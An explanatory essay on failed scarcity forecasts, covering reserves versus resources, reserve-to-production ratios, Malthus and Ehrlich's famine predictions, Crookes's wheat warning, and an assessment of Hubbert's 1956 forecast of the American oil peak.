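# Peak Oil, Malthusian Predictions and What Failed Scarcity Forecasts Show

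## What do scarcity forecasts claim, and how can they fail?

A scarcity forecast is a prediction that people will want more of some material than they can get. In 1798, the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus made the best-known early one, arguing that population, if unchecked, grows faster than the food supply. A Malthusian prediction is a forecast that growing demand, usually from a growing population, will exceed a supply that grows slowly or not at all. Later forecasters applied similar reasoning to coal, metals, fertiliser and above all oil. Peak oil, the most debated of these ideas, is the moment when oil production in a region or the world reaches its highest rate and begins a lasting decline.

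Many scarcity warnings that included dates were wrong, and some were expensive. Australia banned all iron ore exports in 1938 because its government feared exhaustion, and kept the ban until 1960. It is now the world's largest producer and exporter of iron ore (Scholz and Wellmer, 2021, *Endangering the integrity of science by misusing unvalidated models and untested assumptions*). How much a failed forecast should reassure anyone about the next warning depends on what the forecaster claimed and which part of the claim was wrong.

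### Running out, peaking and going short

Someone who says that a material is "running out" may mean that the world will use up the stock, that yearly production will peak and then fall, or that a shortage will hurt people. All three claims have been made about phosphorus, which crops need and which has no substitute. According to Scholz and Wellmer, Cordell and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the stock of phosphate rock, the ore, might be depleted in 50 to 100 years. The same paper put the peak of production in 2033. In 2019, a headline in *The Guardian* announced a phosphate "crisis" that threatened the world's food supply.

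None of these follows from the others. If production traces a symmetrical bell-shaped curve, half of the recoverable material is still in the ground on the day of the peak. Production can also peak because buyers leave: coal consumption is falling in Britain, Germany and the United States, where cheap wind and solar power and climate policy have displaced it, according to Visualizing Energy's *Is the reserve-to-production ratio for fossil fuels a meaningful indicator?* And a shortage can arrive while the oilfields are full, as in the Iran war of 2026, when OPEC's share of world oil output fell from nearly 48 percent in February to 44 percent in March, a drop that JPT's *UAE to exit OPEC after 60 years citing new market reality* records. (OPEC is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries.)

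Careful forecasters say which claim they are making. The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) centered its review of the peak oil debate on whether physical depletion would constrain the global supply of conventional oil before 2030. The question concerns a specific cause, kind of oil and date, so observing that plenty of oil remains does not settle it.

### Resources and reserves

Estimates of how much remains depend on whether they count resources or reserves. The resource is all of a material that geologists think exists in the ground, whether or not anyone can extract it at a profit. Reserves are the part that somebody has found and can extract profitably with present methods and prices. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018), a rulebook widely used in the industry, requires reserves to be discovered, recoverable, commercial and still in the ground.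 Oil that drillers have found but cannot yet produce commercially is a "contingent resource", and recoverable oil that geologists only expect to find is a "prospective resource".

A barrel of oil doesn't count as reserves if nobody has found it or if it costs too much to extract. It can enter the reserves when an explorer finds it, or decades later, when the price rises or an engineer works out a cheaper method. It can drop out again when the price falls.

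Most published totals count proved reserves, which are deliberately cautious estimates. Under the engineers' rules, a probabilistic estimate of proved reserves must have at least a 90 percent chance of being met or exceeded. Adding "probable" reserves lowers the required chance to 50 percent, and adding "possible" reserves lowers it to 10 percent. Proved figures that are estimated honestly should therefore rise gradually as a field ages, even without new discoveries.

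Organizations differ on what they count as a resource. The Society of Petroleum Engineers includes all petroleum in the Earth's crust, recoverable or not, plus what has already been produced. The United States Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) includes only concentrations from which extraction is or might become economic, and excludes past production.

Ultimate recovery is the total amount that people will ever extract from a region, including past production. The US National Academies divide it into cumulative production, proved reserves, "indicated and inferred" reserves and undiscovered resources, of which only the first is measured. Ultimate recovery matters so much in the oil debate because it sets the area under the Hubbert curve, the single bell-shaped production curve that the geologist M. King Hubbert made famous. Scholz and Wellmer argue that nobody can forecast ultimate recovery because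 it depends on future prices and inventions. That seems right for the true total, but engineers can still usefully estimate how much present methods would recover, as long as they state that condition with the estimate, as the Society of Petroleum Engineers requires.

The outcome of a peak oil forecast also depends on what counts as oil. Conventional oil lies in porous, permeable rock, where geological structures trap it in separate pools, and it flows into ordinary wells. Tight oil, or shale oil, lies in rock of very low permeability, and producers extract it by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock. Agencies differ on exactly what counts as conventional oil. Total liquids is the broadest category and includes crude oil, natural gas liquids (light hydrocarbons such as propane that come up with gas), biofuels and other liquid fuels. Newspapers often report total liquids as oil production.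 In 2025 the world produced 74.85 million barrels of crude oil a day and consumed 105.15 million barrels a day of oil in the broad sense, according to the OPEC figures in SHANA's *61st Edition of OPEC's Annual Statistical Bulletin (ASB-2026) launched* (2026). A forecast of a peak in crude oil can therefore turn out differently from a forecast of a peak in total liquids.

### Why reserves grow while people use them

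The world pumped about 27 billion barrels of crude in 2025. Yet proven reserves ended the year 7.3 billion barrels higher, at 1.573 trillion, according to OPEC figures in BB.LV's *Oil Exists* (2026). Countries must have added some 35 billion barrels to their reported reserves that year.

Reserves are a stock that companies replenish, which the USGS describes as a "working inventory". Companies must pay for drilling to prove a deposit, and they have little reason to do that now for ore they will not mine for half a century. So they prove what they need for planning, use some of it, and prove more.

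In 1970, geologists put world copper reserves at about 280 million tons. Miners have since produced about 712 million tons, yet reserves stood at 980 million in 2024. The USGS uses these numbers to show that reserves are not a limit. The 1970 estimate of the whole copper resource, including undiscovered deposits, was also too low. It was 1.6 billion tons, but production since then plus 2024 reserves comes to almost 1.7 billion.

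Much of the growth in reserves comes from poorer ore. Scholz and Wellmer cite a mining rule of thumb that halving the lowest grade worth mining quadruples the tonnage of ore and doubles the metal in it. The average grade of copper ore fell from about 1.65 percent in 1970 to 0.56 percent in 2018, so miners had to dig and crush roughly three times as much ore for each ton of copper.

### How long will it last?

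The simplest way to estimate when a resource will run out is the reserve-to-production ratio, or R/P, which divides reserves by annual production. It gives the number of years the reserves would last if production stayed constant and no reserves were added. OPEC's figures for 2025 are 1,573 billion barrels of reserves and 27.3 billion barrels of annual production, which give a ratio of about 58 years. Dividing the same reserves by total oil demand gives 41 years, but this is a mistake because the demand figure includes liquids that the reserve figure leaves out. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2025* (2025) avoids the mismatch by counting natural gas liquids in both reserves and production and biofuels in neither.

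Consumption seldom stays constant, however. The physicist Albert Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, worked out how long a stock lasts when use grows at a steady rate. Let use start at P a year and grow at rate g. After T years, total use comes to

(P/g) × (e^(gT) − 1).

Set this equal to the reserves R and solve for T:

T = ln(1 + g × R/P) / g.

With an R/P of 50 years, growth of 2 percent a year shortens the life of the reserves to about 35 years, and growth of 7 percent shortens it to 21. The table also gives results for reserves twice and five times as large.

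| Yearly change in use | R/P of 50 years | R/P of 100 years | R/P of 250 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 1% | 69 years | never exhausted | never exhausted |
| Constant | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| Grows 2% | 35 | 55 | 90 |
| Grows 4% | 27 | 40 | 60 |
| Grows 7% | 21 | 30 | 42 |

The bottom row shows the pessimists' best argument. If use grows by 7 percent a year, it doubles every ten years, and finding five times as much material only doubles the time until the material runs out. The top row shows a less familiar case. If use shrinks by 1 percent a year, a stock worth 100 years of present use never runs out, because total future use never exceeds the stock.

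Bartlett openly assumed that use grows at a constant rate until the last ton and then falls abruptly to zero. Bartlett thought the model worth studying because governments and businesses said they wanted steady growth. It is an implausible description of how a material would run out, since the last tons would hardly be as cheap as the first.

The larger problem is that both calculations hold R fixed. In 1950 the world's R/P for oil was about 20 years, on Scholz and Wellmer's figures, so a reader who took this as the time left would have expected oil to run out by 1970. Allowing for growth of 7 percent a year makes the prediction worse, since the formula then gives 12 to 13 years, with exhaustion around 1963. The ratio instead rose to 35.2 years in 1983 and 41.6 in 2007, according to BP's *Oil R/P ratios*, and to 55 in 2018, according to Scholz and Wellmer. In the United States it fell to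 about 10 years in the 1960s and has stayed near there, apart from a rise during the shale boom. Visualizing Energy's explanation is that companies stopped investing in capacity that would earn nothing until decades later. Many readers of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, similarly took its reserve tables as predictions of when resources would run out.

R/P is still useful as a gauge of how urgently an industry needs to explore, according to Scholz and Wellmer, who treat a ratio that falls year after year as an early warning. But a rising ratio is weaker evidence of plenty than it looks. State-owned companies hold about 90 percent of the world's oil reserves and disclose little about how they estimate them, and since the 1980s OPEC has based its members' production quotas partly on the reserves they report, as Visualizing Energy notes. Venezuela alone reports 303.7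 billion barrels, almost a fifth of the world total that OPEC publishes, and much of it is heavy oil that is very expensive to process. Excluding Venezuela's reserves would lower the ratio from 58 years to about 46.

### Five ways to be wrong

A scarcity forecast can be wrong about the date, quantity, mechanism or consequence it predicts, or about the condition it assumes. Many failed forecasts were wrong about more than one of these.

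A forecast can get the date of a shortage wrong even if the shortage eventually comes. When Scholz and Wellmer asked 16 phosphorus practitioners about the claim that the world would deplete its phosphate in 50 to 100 years, 15 called it basically wrong, but three respondents objected only to the time frame and still expected depletion at some point. Anyone who agrees with those three has reason to prepare later, but not to stop preparing. However, a forecaster can blame the timing every time a forecast fails. The claim that oil will peak "eventually" cannot be refuted and is of little use to a planner.

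Errors of quantity are mistakes about the size of the stock or the height of the peak. Scholz and Wellmer attribute the phosphate forecast to such an error, because Cordell and colleagues added past production to the reserves of the day and treated the sum as the total that would ever be recovered. A wrong quantity usually makes the date wrong too, but by less than one might expect. In the table, doubling the stock at 2 percent growth postpones exhaustion by only 20 years.

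A forecaster can also make an error of mechanism, correctly predicting that production will fall but for the wrong reason. The economist William Stanley Jevons warned in 1865 that Britain would run short of coal. Britain did give up most of its coal use, but it did so because oil and gas were cheaper, and large deposits remain untouched. Judging the forecast only by whether coal use fell would give Jevons credit despite his faulty reasoning.

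Forecasters often assert the consequence, that a physical event will harm people, without arguing for it. For example, the world spends less than five dollars per person per year on phosphorus, by Scholz and Wellmer's figures, so the price could rise several times over without costing the average consumer much. Poor farmers who buy fertiliser would feel the increase far sooner. Phosphate could therefore become more expensive, as forecast, without causing a famine, or it could cause hardship that the average doesn't show.

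Some forecasts also depend on conditions, such as "with present methods" or "at current rates of use". If the condition stops holding, later events don't test the forecast. For example, some estimates of American oil assumed ordinary wells, but producers now also use horizontal drilling and fracturing to extract oil from shale. Shale formations held 60 percent of the country's 46 billion barrels of proved reserves at the end of 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. Crude Oil and Natural Gas Proved Reserves, Year-end 2024* (2026).

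A forecast is self-defeating when its warning prompts action that prevents what it predicted. Scholz and Wellmer believe, for example, that the scarcity fears of the 1970s set off a boom in mineral exploration. Calling a forecast self-defeating requires evidence that people acted because of the warning, and not because prices had risen anyway. Similarly, a condition counts as part of a forecast only if the forecaster stated it at the outset, so a defender can't excuse a failed forecast by adding one later.

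## Did the Malthusian predictions of famine fail?

Malthus wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) against thinkers such as William Godwin, who expected reason to improve society without limit. He described a population pressure that he believed had been at work throughout history, and he never said when famine would come. Later writers predicted catastrophes by specific dates, and those catastrophes did not happen.

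### The argument of 1798

Malthus assumed that people need food and will go on having children much as they always have. In the young United States, where land was plentiful, the population was doubling every 25 years, and he took this as the rate at which people multiply when nothing stops them. Such growth is geometric (1, 2, 4, 8, 16). He argued that the food supply could at best grow arithmetically, by the same amount in each period, because farmers run out of good land and get less from each further effort.

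Malthus put Britain's population at 7 million and assumed that its farmers could add enough food for another 7 million people every 25 years, an assumption he thought generous. After a century there would be food for 35 million people, but unchecked growth would have produced a population of 112 million.

Those 112 million people could never exist, so something must constantly limit the population. Preventive checks reduce births, and by these Malthus mainly meant couples putting off marriage because they could not afford a family. Positive checks increase deaths through poor food, disease, overwork and war, and finally through famine when the other checks are not enough.

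Malthus also did the calculation for the whole world, starting from one billion people. After 225 years, in 2023, population would have multiplied by 512 and food by 10. The world now has about 8.3 billion people, who on average eat better than people did in 1798, so food production has grown roughly as much as Malthus allowed, though not in equal steps. Since 2000 alone, farmers have come to feed about two billion more people. His larger mistake was about population, which grew far less than his geometric rate implied. Its growth has slowed in the past sixty years because couples had fewer children, not because more people died.

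### Why inventions did not make people richer

Economists have turned Malthus's reasoning into a small model. In the version that Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, use, output per worker is

y = (AX/L)^α,

where L is the number of workers, X the amount of land, A the level of technology, and α a number between 0 and 1. With land fixed, more workers means less output for each. Parents spend a constant share γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ, so every adult raises γy/ρ surviving children. The population stops changing when each adult raises exactly one (the model gives every child a single parent), which happens when

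y = ρ/γ.

Technology does not appear in this expression. A better plough increases income for a while, but people respond by raising more children, and the larger population divides the gain until income returns to its original level. Long-run population, however, is proportional to AX, so doubling technology eventually doubles the number of people. The table shows one such doubling over time, with α set at one half.

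| Generations after the improvement | Population | Income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Before it | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 141 |
| 1 | 141 | 119 |
| 2 | 168 | 109 |
| 3 | 183 | 104 |
| 4 | 192 | 102 |
| Long run | 200 | 100 |

A plague has the opposite effect. The Black Death of 1348 to 1350 left fewer people on the same land, so incomes rose, then fell again as the population recovered. Studies of individual countries often use separate equations for births and deaths, as *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era* does for Germany between 1730 and 1870. The preventive check is measured by how much births rise when wages rise, and the positive check by how much deaths fall.

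If the model describes the world before industry, technically advanced societies should have been more densely populated than others but no richer. Ashraf and Galor tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used the number of years since each country's people took up farming as a proxy for technology, because early farmers had a head start in writing, metalworking and transport. In 1500, among the 31 countries with income estimates, 1 percent more years of farming went with 1.34 percent more people per square kilometre but only 0.16 percent more income per head. For land that was 1 percent more productive, the figures were 0.58 and 0.04 percent. Neither income effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

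Some hidden advantage might have produced both early farming and dense settlement. To rule this out, Ashraf and Galor used only the differences in when farming began that came from how many wild plants and animals in each region could be domesticated. This method gave an even larger effect on density, about 2.1 percent, in the 96 countries with the necessary data.

The income results are weaker. They cover only 31 countries, and any estimate of incomes in 1500 involves guesswork. The 0.16 estimate has a standard error of 0.14, so the true effect could be 0.4, and weighting the countries by population raises the estimate to 0.28. Better technology may therefore have made people a little richer, but it still seems to have mostly increased the population, as Malthus would have expected.

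### Why the model stopped fitting

Income per head has risen about tenfold in the past two centuries, according to Ashraf and Galor, which the Malthusian model does not allow for. In that model, one improvement raises incomes for only a few generations. Industrial societies produced improvements faster than population could grow to absorb them, and earned a growing share of their income from sources other than land. Population growth may even have helped. The economist Ester Boserup argued that denser populations push people to find better techniques, and *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* treats this effect as essential to any model of the world after Malthus.

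The link between income and births also reversed. In what demographers call the demographic transition, death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve. The population surges because births stay high for a time. Births then fall too, because more children survive and parents need to have fewer, girls stay in school longer, contraception becomes available, and children cost more to raise. Population growth slows and eventually stops.

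The famous warnings of the 1960s came in the middle of the surge. World fertility has fallen from about 5.3 children per woman in 1963 to about 2.2 now, according to James's *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children* (2026). IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports UN estimates of 3.3 for 1990 and 2.3 for 2024, and a projected population peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) put the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* describes newer research that puts the peak thirty years earlier and 1.3 billion lower.

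An extrapolation from 1960 shows how badly a forecaster could go wrong by ignoring the transition. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026 (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). They had fitted a curve in which the growth rate rises with the number of people. Population did grow this way through most of human history, according to work by the economist Michael Kremer that Ashraf and Galor cite. But the growth rate peaked within a decade of the forecast and has fallen ever since.

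### Crookes and the wheat shortage of 1931

In *Address of the President before the British Association* (1898), the chemist William Crookes warned that Britain and other wheat-eating nations stood in "deadly peril of not having enough to eat". He counted 371 million bread-eaters in the world in 1871 and 516.5 million in 1898. They needed 2,324 million bushels of wheat a year for food and seed, and the latest harvest had yielded 1,921 million. Stocks from earlier harvests had covered most of the gap, but those were now gone.

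Until then farmers had met rising demand by ploughing new land, but Crookes argued from a survey of the exporting countries that little was left. The United States, he wrote, had practically no unused prairie suitable for wheat, and he expected it to be importing wheat within a generation. He added that Russia was exporting grain its own peasants needed, that most of Siberia was too cold, and that Canada had added fewer than 500,000 acres of wheat since 1884.

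Crookes expected a serious shortage by 1931 if population kept growing as it had, according to a *Nature* review of *The Wheat Problem*, the book based on his address. His figures imply growth of about 1.2 percent a year. At that rate, some 775 million bread-eaters would have needed about 3.5 billion bushels of wheat in 1931, or 1.8 times the 1897–98 harvest.

To avoid the shortage, Crookes called on chemists to make nitrogen fertilizer from the air, so that the same soil could bear more grain. Air is 78 percent nitrogen, but plants cannot use the gas, and wheat needs nitrogen in a form its roots can take up. Farmers who wanted more usable nitrogen had to buy guano from Peru, saltpetre from Chile or ammonia salts recovered from coal, all of which were in limited supply. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent for making ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen over iron at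 high pressure and temperature. Carl Bosch then developed the process on an industrial scale.

By 1931, the year Crookes had predicted a wheat shortage, there was a glut and prices had collapsed. He had underestimated how much land farmers in Canada and elsewhere would still bring under wheat, and the United States never became the dependent importer he foresaw. Most wheat farmers still used little or no synthetic nitrogen, so Haber's work does not explain why Crookes's date was wrong, although many accounts credit chemists with preventing the shortage.

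But over a longer period, he was right about nitrogen. Erisman (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimates that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, mainly because of nitrogen from the Haber-Bosch process. The world's population roughly quadrupled in that time, so farmland must also have expanded, by a factor of about 1.7. Erisman estimates that the process was feeding 48 percent of humanity in 2008. This figure depends on a guess about how farming would have developed without Haber-Bosch (Erisman allows a 20 percent gain in productivity from other improvements between 1950 and 2000), but the energy scholar Vaclav Smil had independently estimated about 40 percent for the end of the twentieth century.

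Farmers waste much of this nitrogen. They applied about 100 million tonnes of it in 2005, but people consumed only 17 million tonnes in crops, dairy products and meat. Much of the rest ends up in rivers, coastal waters and the air, where it feeds algal blooms and adds to greenhouse warming.

### *Famine 1975!* and *The Population Bomb*

In 1967 the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* They argued that by 1975 the hungry countries would need more grain than the United States could spare. They urged Washington to practise triage, sending food only where it could make a difference, and they classed India and Egypt as beyond saving.

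Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, published *The Population Bomb* the following year. He had written it with his wife Anne after a visit to Delhi. The book opens with the claim that the battle to feed humanity is lost. It predicts that hundreds of millions of people will starve to death in the 1970s regardless of any emergency programmes, and that nothing can prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Ehrlich also wrote that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980.

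Famines did occur in the 1970s, in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia among other places, but they killed far fewer people than Ehrlich predicted. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* reports that "great famines", those with at least 100,000 deaths, killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, Ehrlich predicted more than twenty times as many deaths in one decade as great famines caused from 1970 to 2022. The forecast would still fail if the toll included smaller famines and everyone who died of disease while undernourished, because Ehrlich also expected the overall death rate to rise, and it fell. India has added far more than 200 million people and now exports rice.

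The annual death toll from famine had dropped sharply before either book appeared. The policies of Mao's Great Leap Forward caused the worst famine on record, which killed about 30 million people in China between 1959 and 1961. Alex de Waal, who studies famine, calls the later decline "one of the great unacknowledged triumphs of our lifetime" (quoted in Our World in Data).

### The Green Revolution

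Plant breeders had already begun to change the outlook for food. Traditional wheat grows tall when given plenty of nitrogen, then falls over under the weight of its grain. Norman Borlaug, an American working in Mexico, bred short, stiff-stemmed wheat that stayed upright, and breeders in the Philippines did the same for rice. Farmers could now apply much more fertiliser and harvest far more from each field. Indian and Pakistani farmers were sowing the Mexican wheat when the Paddocks and Ehrlich were writing, and harvests rose steeply within a few years. People soon called this the Green Revolution.

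The new seeds did little without water and fertiliser, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from breeding alone. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed* attributes the jump in yields during the 20th century to a combination of fertiliser, better varieties, irrigation and machinery. Worldwide, food per person has risen since the 1960s while the population has more than doubled. Borlaug, who was more cautious than many of his admirers, said when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 that the new crops had bought a breathing space of perhaps three decades and that population growth had to slow, as it since has.

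About 645 million people, or 7.8 percent of the world, still went hungry in 2025, down from 8.6 percent in 2022, according to WFP's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026). The figure in 2006 was around 850 million, out of a smaller population, but the comparison is rough because the UN has since changed its methods. Progress has also been very uneven, and in 2025 Africa had more hungry people than any other continent for the first time, at 309 million (UN News, 2026).

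### Famine without a shortage of food

All of these forecasters assumed that famine comes when there is too little food per person. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that this is often false. In Bengal in 1943, the food supply was only slightly below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and farm labourers and fishermen could no longer afford it. In Bangladesh in 1974, more food was available per person than in the years on either side. Floods had put rural labourers out of work, and they starved even though there was rice in the markets. Some historians dispute the harvest figures for Bengal, and Sen never denied that crop failures can cause famines. But a forecast based only on food per person will miss famines that begin with lost wages or a jump in prices.

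That division would not have picked out the famines of recent decades either. In the World Peace Foundation's *War Famines* (2026), de Waal and Kait Bell link every recent great famine to war, genocide or both. The last great famine in a country at peace was North Korea's in the 1990s. They find that bad weather or an economic slump no longer causes great famines in a country once its GDP per head reaches about $1,100 (in 2011 dollars). War can push a country back below that level, as it did in Syria and Yemen. About one war in ten leads to a great famine.

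This makes the fall in deaths less secure than the harvests suggest, because better wheat won't prevent an army from starving a city. The number of new great famines per decade has dropped only from about five before 1950 to about four since. These famines have become much less deadly, but the foundation's figures show as many deaths in the latest five years as from 1990 to 2000, and famine continues in Sudan.

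### Verdicts on Ehrlich

Ehrlich never accepted that he had been fundamentally wrong. In a 2009 essay, *The Population Bomb Revisited*, he and Anne Ehrlich called it a tactical error to have included scenarios, imagined histories of the coming years that critics then read as predictions. They also said that the book had been too optimistic, since it had underrated threats such as climate change. The point about scenarios is fair as far as it goes. But the hundreds of millions of deaths came in the opening lines, as a plain statement about the 1970s, and damage to the climate is a different prediction from the one that failed. (Whether warnings like Ehrlich's helped to prevent famine is a separate question.)

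Paul Ehrlich died on March 13, 2026, aged 93, and his death revived the argument over his predictions. In *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, Kovarik (2026) portrayed him sympathetically as a scientist who felt a duty to speak out. A tribute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* called him a visionary. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) responded that he had supported supplying American helicopters and surgical instruments for a campaign of forced sterilization in India.

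In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, the geographer Danny Dorling (2026) credits *The Population Bomb* with helping to spread contraception and access to abortion, but judges that events did not justify its emphasis on population. He also recalls the bet on metal prices that Ehrlich lost to the economist Julian Simon. Dorling goes too far when he argues that environmental impact has nothing to do with the number of people. He starts from Ehrlich and John Holdren's 1971 equation, in which impact equals population times affluence times technology (I = P × A × T). Because affluence here means consumption per person, he replaces A with total consumption divided by population and cancels P. The algebra is correct, but total consumption still depends on how many consumers there are.

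Dorling is more convincing about how people used the forecast. He writes that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China, and that Ehrlich expressed no regret about either. India had run a national family planning programme since 1952, so the book can't have started it. But the book's prediction that hundreds of millions would die anyway made coercion easier to defend.

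## How accurate was Hubbert's forecast of American oil?

Unlike Ehrlich's forecast, which failed within a decade, the best-known forecast about oil got the timing right but was too low on nearly every quantity. In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, then a senior geologist at Shell, told a meeting of oilmen in San Antonio that American crude oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970, the year he had predicted using the higher of his two estimates of how much oil there was, and then declined for 38 years. In 2018 it passed the 1970 record.

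### The forecast of 1956

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), Hubbert started from two facts: production of a finite resource begins and ends at zero, and the area under the production curve equals the total amount that will ever be extracted. These facts do not determine the curve's shape.

Hubbert adapted his estimate of ultimate recovery from those of other geologists. Lewis Weeks of Standard Oil of New Jersey had estimated 110 billion barrels for the land area of the United States. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recovery practices had improved, then added 20 billion for offshore fields. In case the total of 150 billion was too low, he also drew a curve for 200 billion. He pointed out that the extra 50 billion equalled eight fields the size of the East Texas oil field.

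Hubbert drew the curves by hand on a grid in which each rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels. If total recovery was 150 billion barrels, the area under the curve had to equal six rectangles, and Americans had already used just over two. Production was still rising, so the peak had to lie ahead, but each further year of growth left less oil for the decline, which had to be long because ageing fields release their oil slowly. Hubbert found that he could hardly draw a curve that peaked far from 1965. His higher estimate of 200 billion barrels added two rectangles, which moved the peak only to about 1970.

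Hubbert made two other forecasts the same way. For American natural gas, he assumed an ultimate recovery of 850 trillion cubic feet and expected production to peak around 1970 at about 14 trillion a year. For the world's crude oil, he assumed an ultimate recovery of 1,250 billion barrels and expected production to peak around 2000 at two and a half times the 1956 rate.

Other forecasters had reached similar dates for American oil, and Brandt (2009) lists several in *Methods of forecasting future oil supply*, part of UKERC's review of the peak oil debate. In 1953 Eugene Ayres predicted a peak in 1960 if ultimate recovery was 100 billion barrels and in 1970 if it was 200 billion. Analysts at Chase Manhattan Bank published a forecast of 1970 a month before Hubbert's speech. The forecast depended mainly on the estimate of ultimate recovery, and anyone who accepted a figure of up to 200 billion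 barrels was likely to predict a peak by about 1970.

### The logistic curve

Hubbert later gave his curve a formula. Let Q be the oil produced so far, U ultimate recovery and P yearly production. P must be zero when Q is zero and again when Q reaches U. The simplest expression that meets both conditions is

P = kQ(1 − Q/U),

where k is the growth rate at the very beginning, when Q is tiny. This is the logistic equation, which the mathematician Pierre François Verhulst had devised for populations. Production is highest when half the oil is gone (Q = U/2), and its peak rate is kU/4.

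With k = 0.06 and U = 200 billion barrels, the peak rate is 0.06 × 200 / 4 = 3.0 billion barrels a year. The table shows this example over its production life.

| Oil produced so far (billion barrels) | Years before or after the peak | Production (billion barrels a year) | Production as a share of oil produced so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 before | 1.3 | 5.25% |
| 50 | 18 before | 2.25 | 4.5% |
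| 100 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| 150 | 18 after | 2.25 | 1.5% |
| 175 | 32 after | 1.3 | 0.75% |

Doubling the total recoverable oil, U, from 200 to 400 billion barrels doubles the height of the peak but delays it by only about 12 years, if the early history is the same. In the early decades cumulative production, Q, grows by about 6 percent a year, so it doubles every ln 2 / 0.06 = 11.6 years. Production peaks when half the oil has been extracted, and with twice as much oil, Q takes one more doubling to reach that point.

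The delay is slightly longer if both curves have to start from the 52.5 billion barrels that Americans had produced by the beginning of 1956. The time left until the peak is then

T = ln(U/52.5 − 1) / k,

which gives 10 years for an ultimate recovery of 150 billion barrels, 17 years for 200 billion and 31 years for 400 billion. A forecaster who was wrong by a factor of two about the country's oil would have missed the peak by 14 years. (The 17 years point to 1973, slightly later than Hubbert's 1970, because he had drawn his curve freehand.)

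The equation also offers a way to estimate U from production figures alone. Dividing both sides by Q gives

P/Q = k − (k/U)Q,

which is a straight line. An analyst plots P/Q against Q, draws a line through the points and extends it until P/Q reaches zero, where Q equals U. In the table, P/Q falls from 4.5 percent at 50 billion barrels to 3 percent at 100 billion, and at that slope it reaches zero at 200 billion. Resilience's *M. King Hubbert's Lower 48 Prediction Revisited* applied the method to output from the 48 contiguous states between 1942 and 1970 and obtained about 196 billion barrels.

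The method can fail badly when production is still far from its peak, because very different totals fit the early data almost equally well. Brandt cites a fit to world production before 1970 that gave an ultimate recovery of 2.57 quadrillion barrels, about a thousand times the USGS estimates.

There is also no firm reason why production should follow this curve. In one argument Brandt reviews, discoveries speed up as geologists learn from each find where to look, then slow down as less oil is left to find. If the rate of discovery is proportional to both the amount already found and the amount left, cumulative discoveries follow the logistic curve. Production need not follow discoveries at a fixed interval, though, because governments and companies can hold it back. Another argument is that the output of thousands of fields should average out to a bell shape, as the totals of many dice rolls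 do. But oil producers, unlike dice rolls, are not independent, because they respond to the same prices, wars and recessions.

### How each forecast turned out

Hubbert's higher case gave the right date for the peak in American oil production, but his lower case, which he had treated as his main estimate, was five years early. This was a good result for a forecast made 14 years ahead, though it was partly luck. State regulators were holding production down to support prices, and from 1957 to 1968 Texas kept more than half of its capacity shut. In a USGS study, *Future Petroleum Producing Capacity of the United States*, Zapp (1962) estimated the country's capacity at the start of 1957 at about 3.6 billion barrels a year, slightly more than it actually produced in 1970. Hubbert's curve did not account for the regulators' limits, and without them production might have peaked earlier and at a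 higher level.

Hubbert underestimated the height of the peak. His higher curve reached 3 billion barrels a year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*, but production in 1970 was 3.5 billion, about 17 percent more.

The decline was also slower than he had drawn it. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) gives a low in annual output of 1.8 billion barrels in 2008, which implies an average fall of about 1.7 percent a year. If the curve in the worked example peaks in 1970, it falls by 2.8 percent a year and reaches 1.0 billion barrels in 2008. Vaclav Smil, in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, found that output in 2000 was 2.3 times what Hubbert's symmetrical decline implied. Hubbert himself had written in 1956 that better recovery methods would probably make the decline gentler without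 moving the peak.

Cumulative production reached 239 billion barrels by 2021, according to Deming's figures, well above Hubbert's higher total. Part of the excess is oil from Alaska, which was not yet a state in 1956 and which Hubbert's total left out. USGS geologists once roughly estimated that Alaska would yield 30 billion barrels in all. Subtracting that amount leaves 209 billion, still more than Hubbert's higher total.

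Shale drilling accounts for much of the recent growth, but the country would probably have passed 200 billion barrels without it. Output stayed below its 1970 level until 2018, so the country produced at most about 49 billion barrels between 2009 and 2021. It must therefore have produced at least 190 billion by the end of 2008, when it was still producing 1.8 billion a year.

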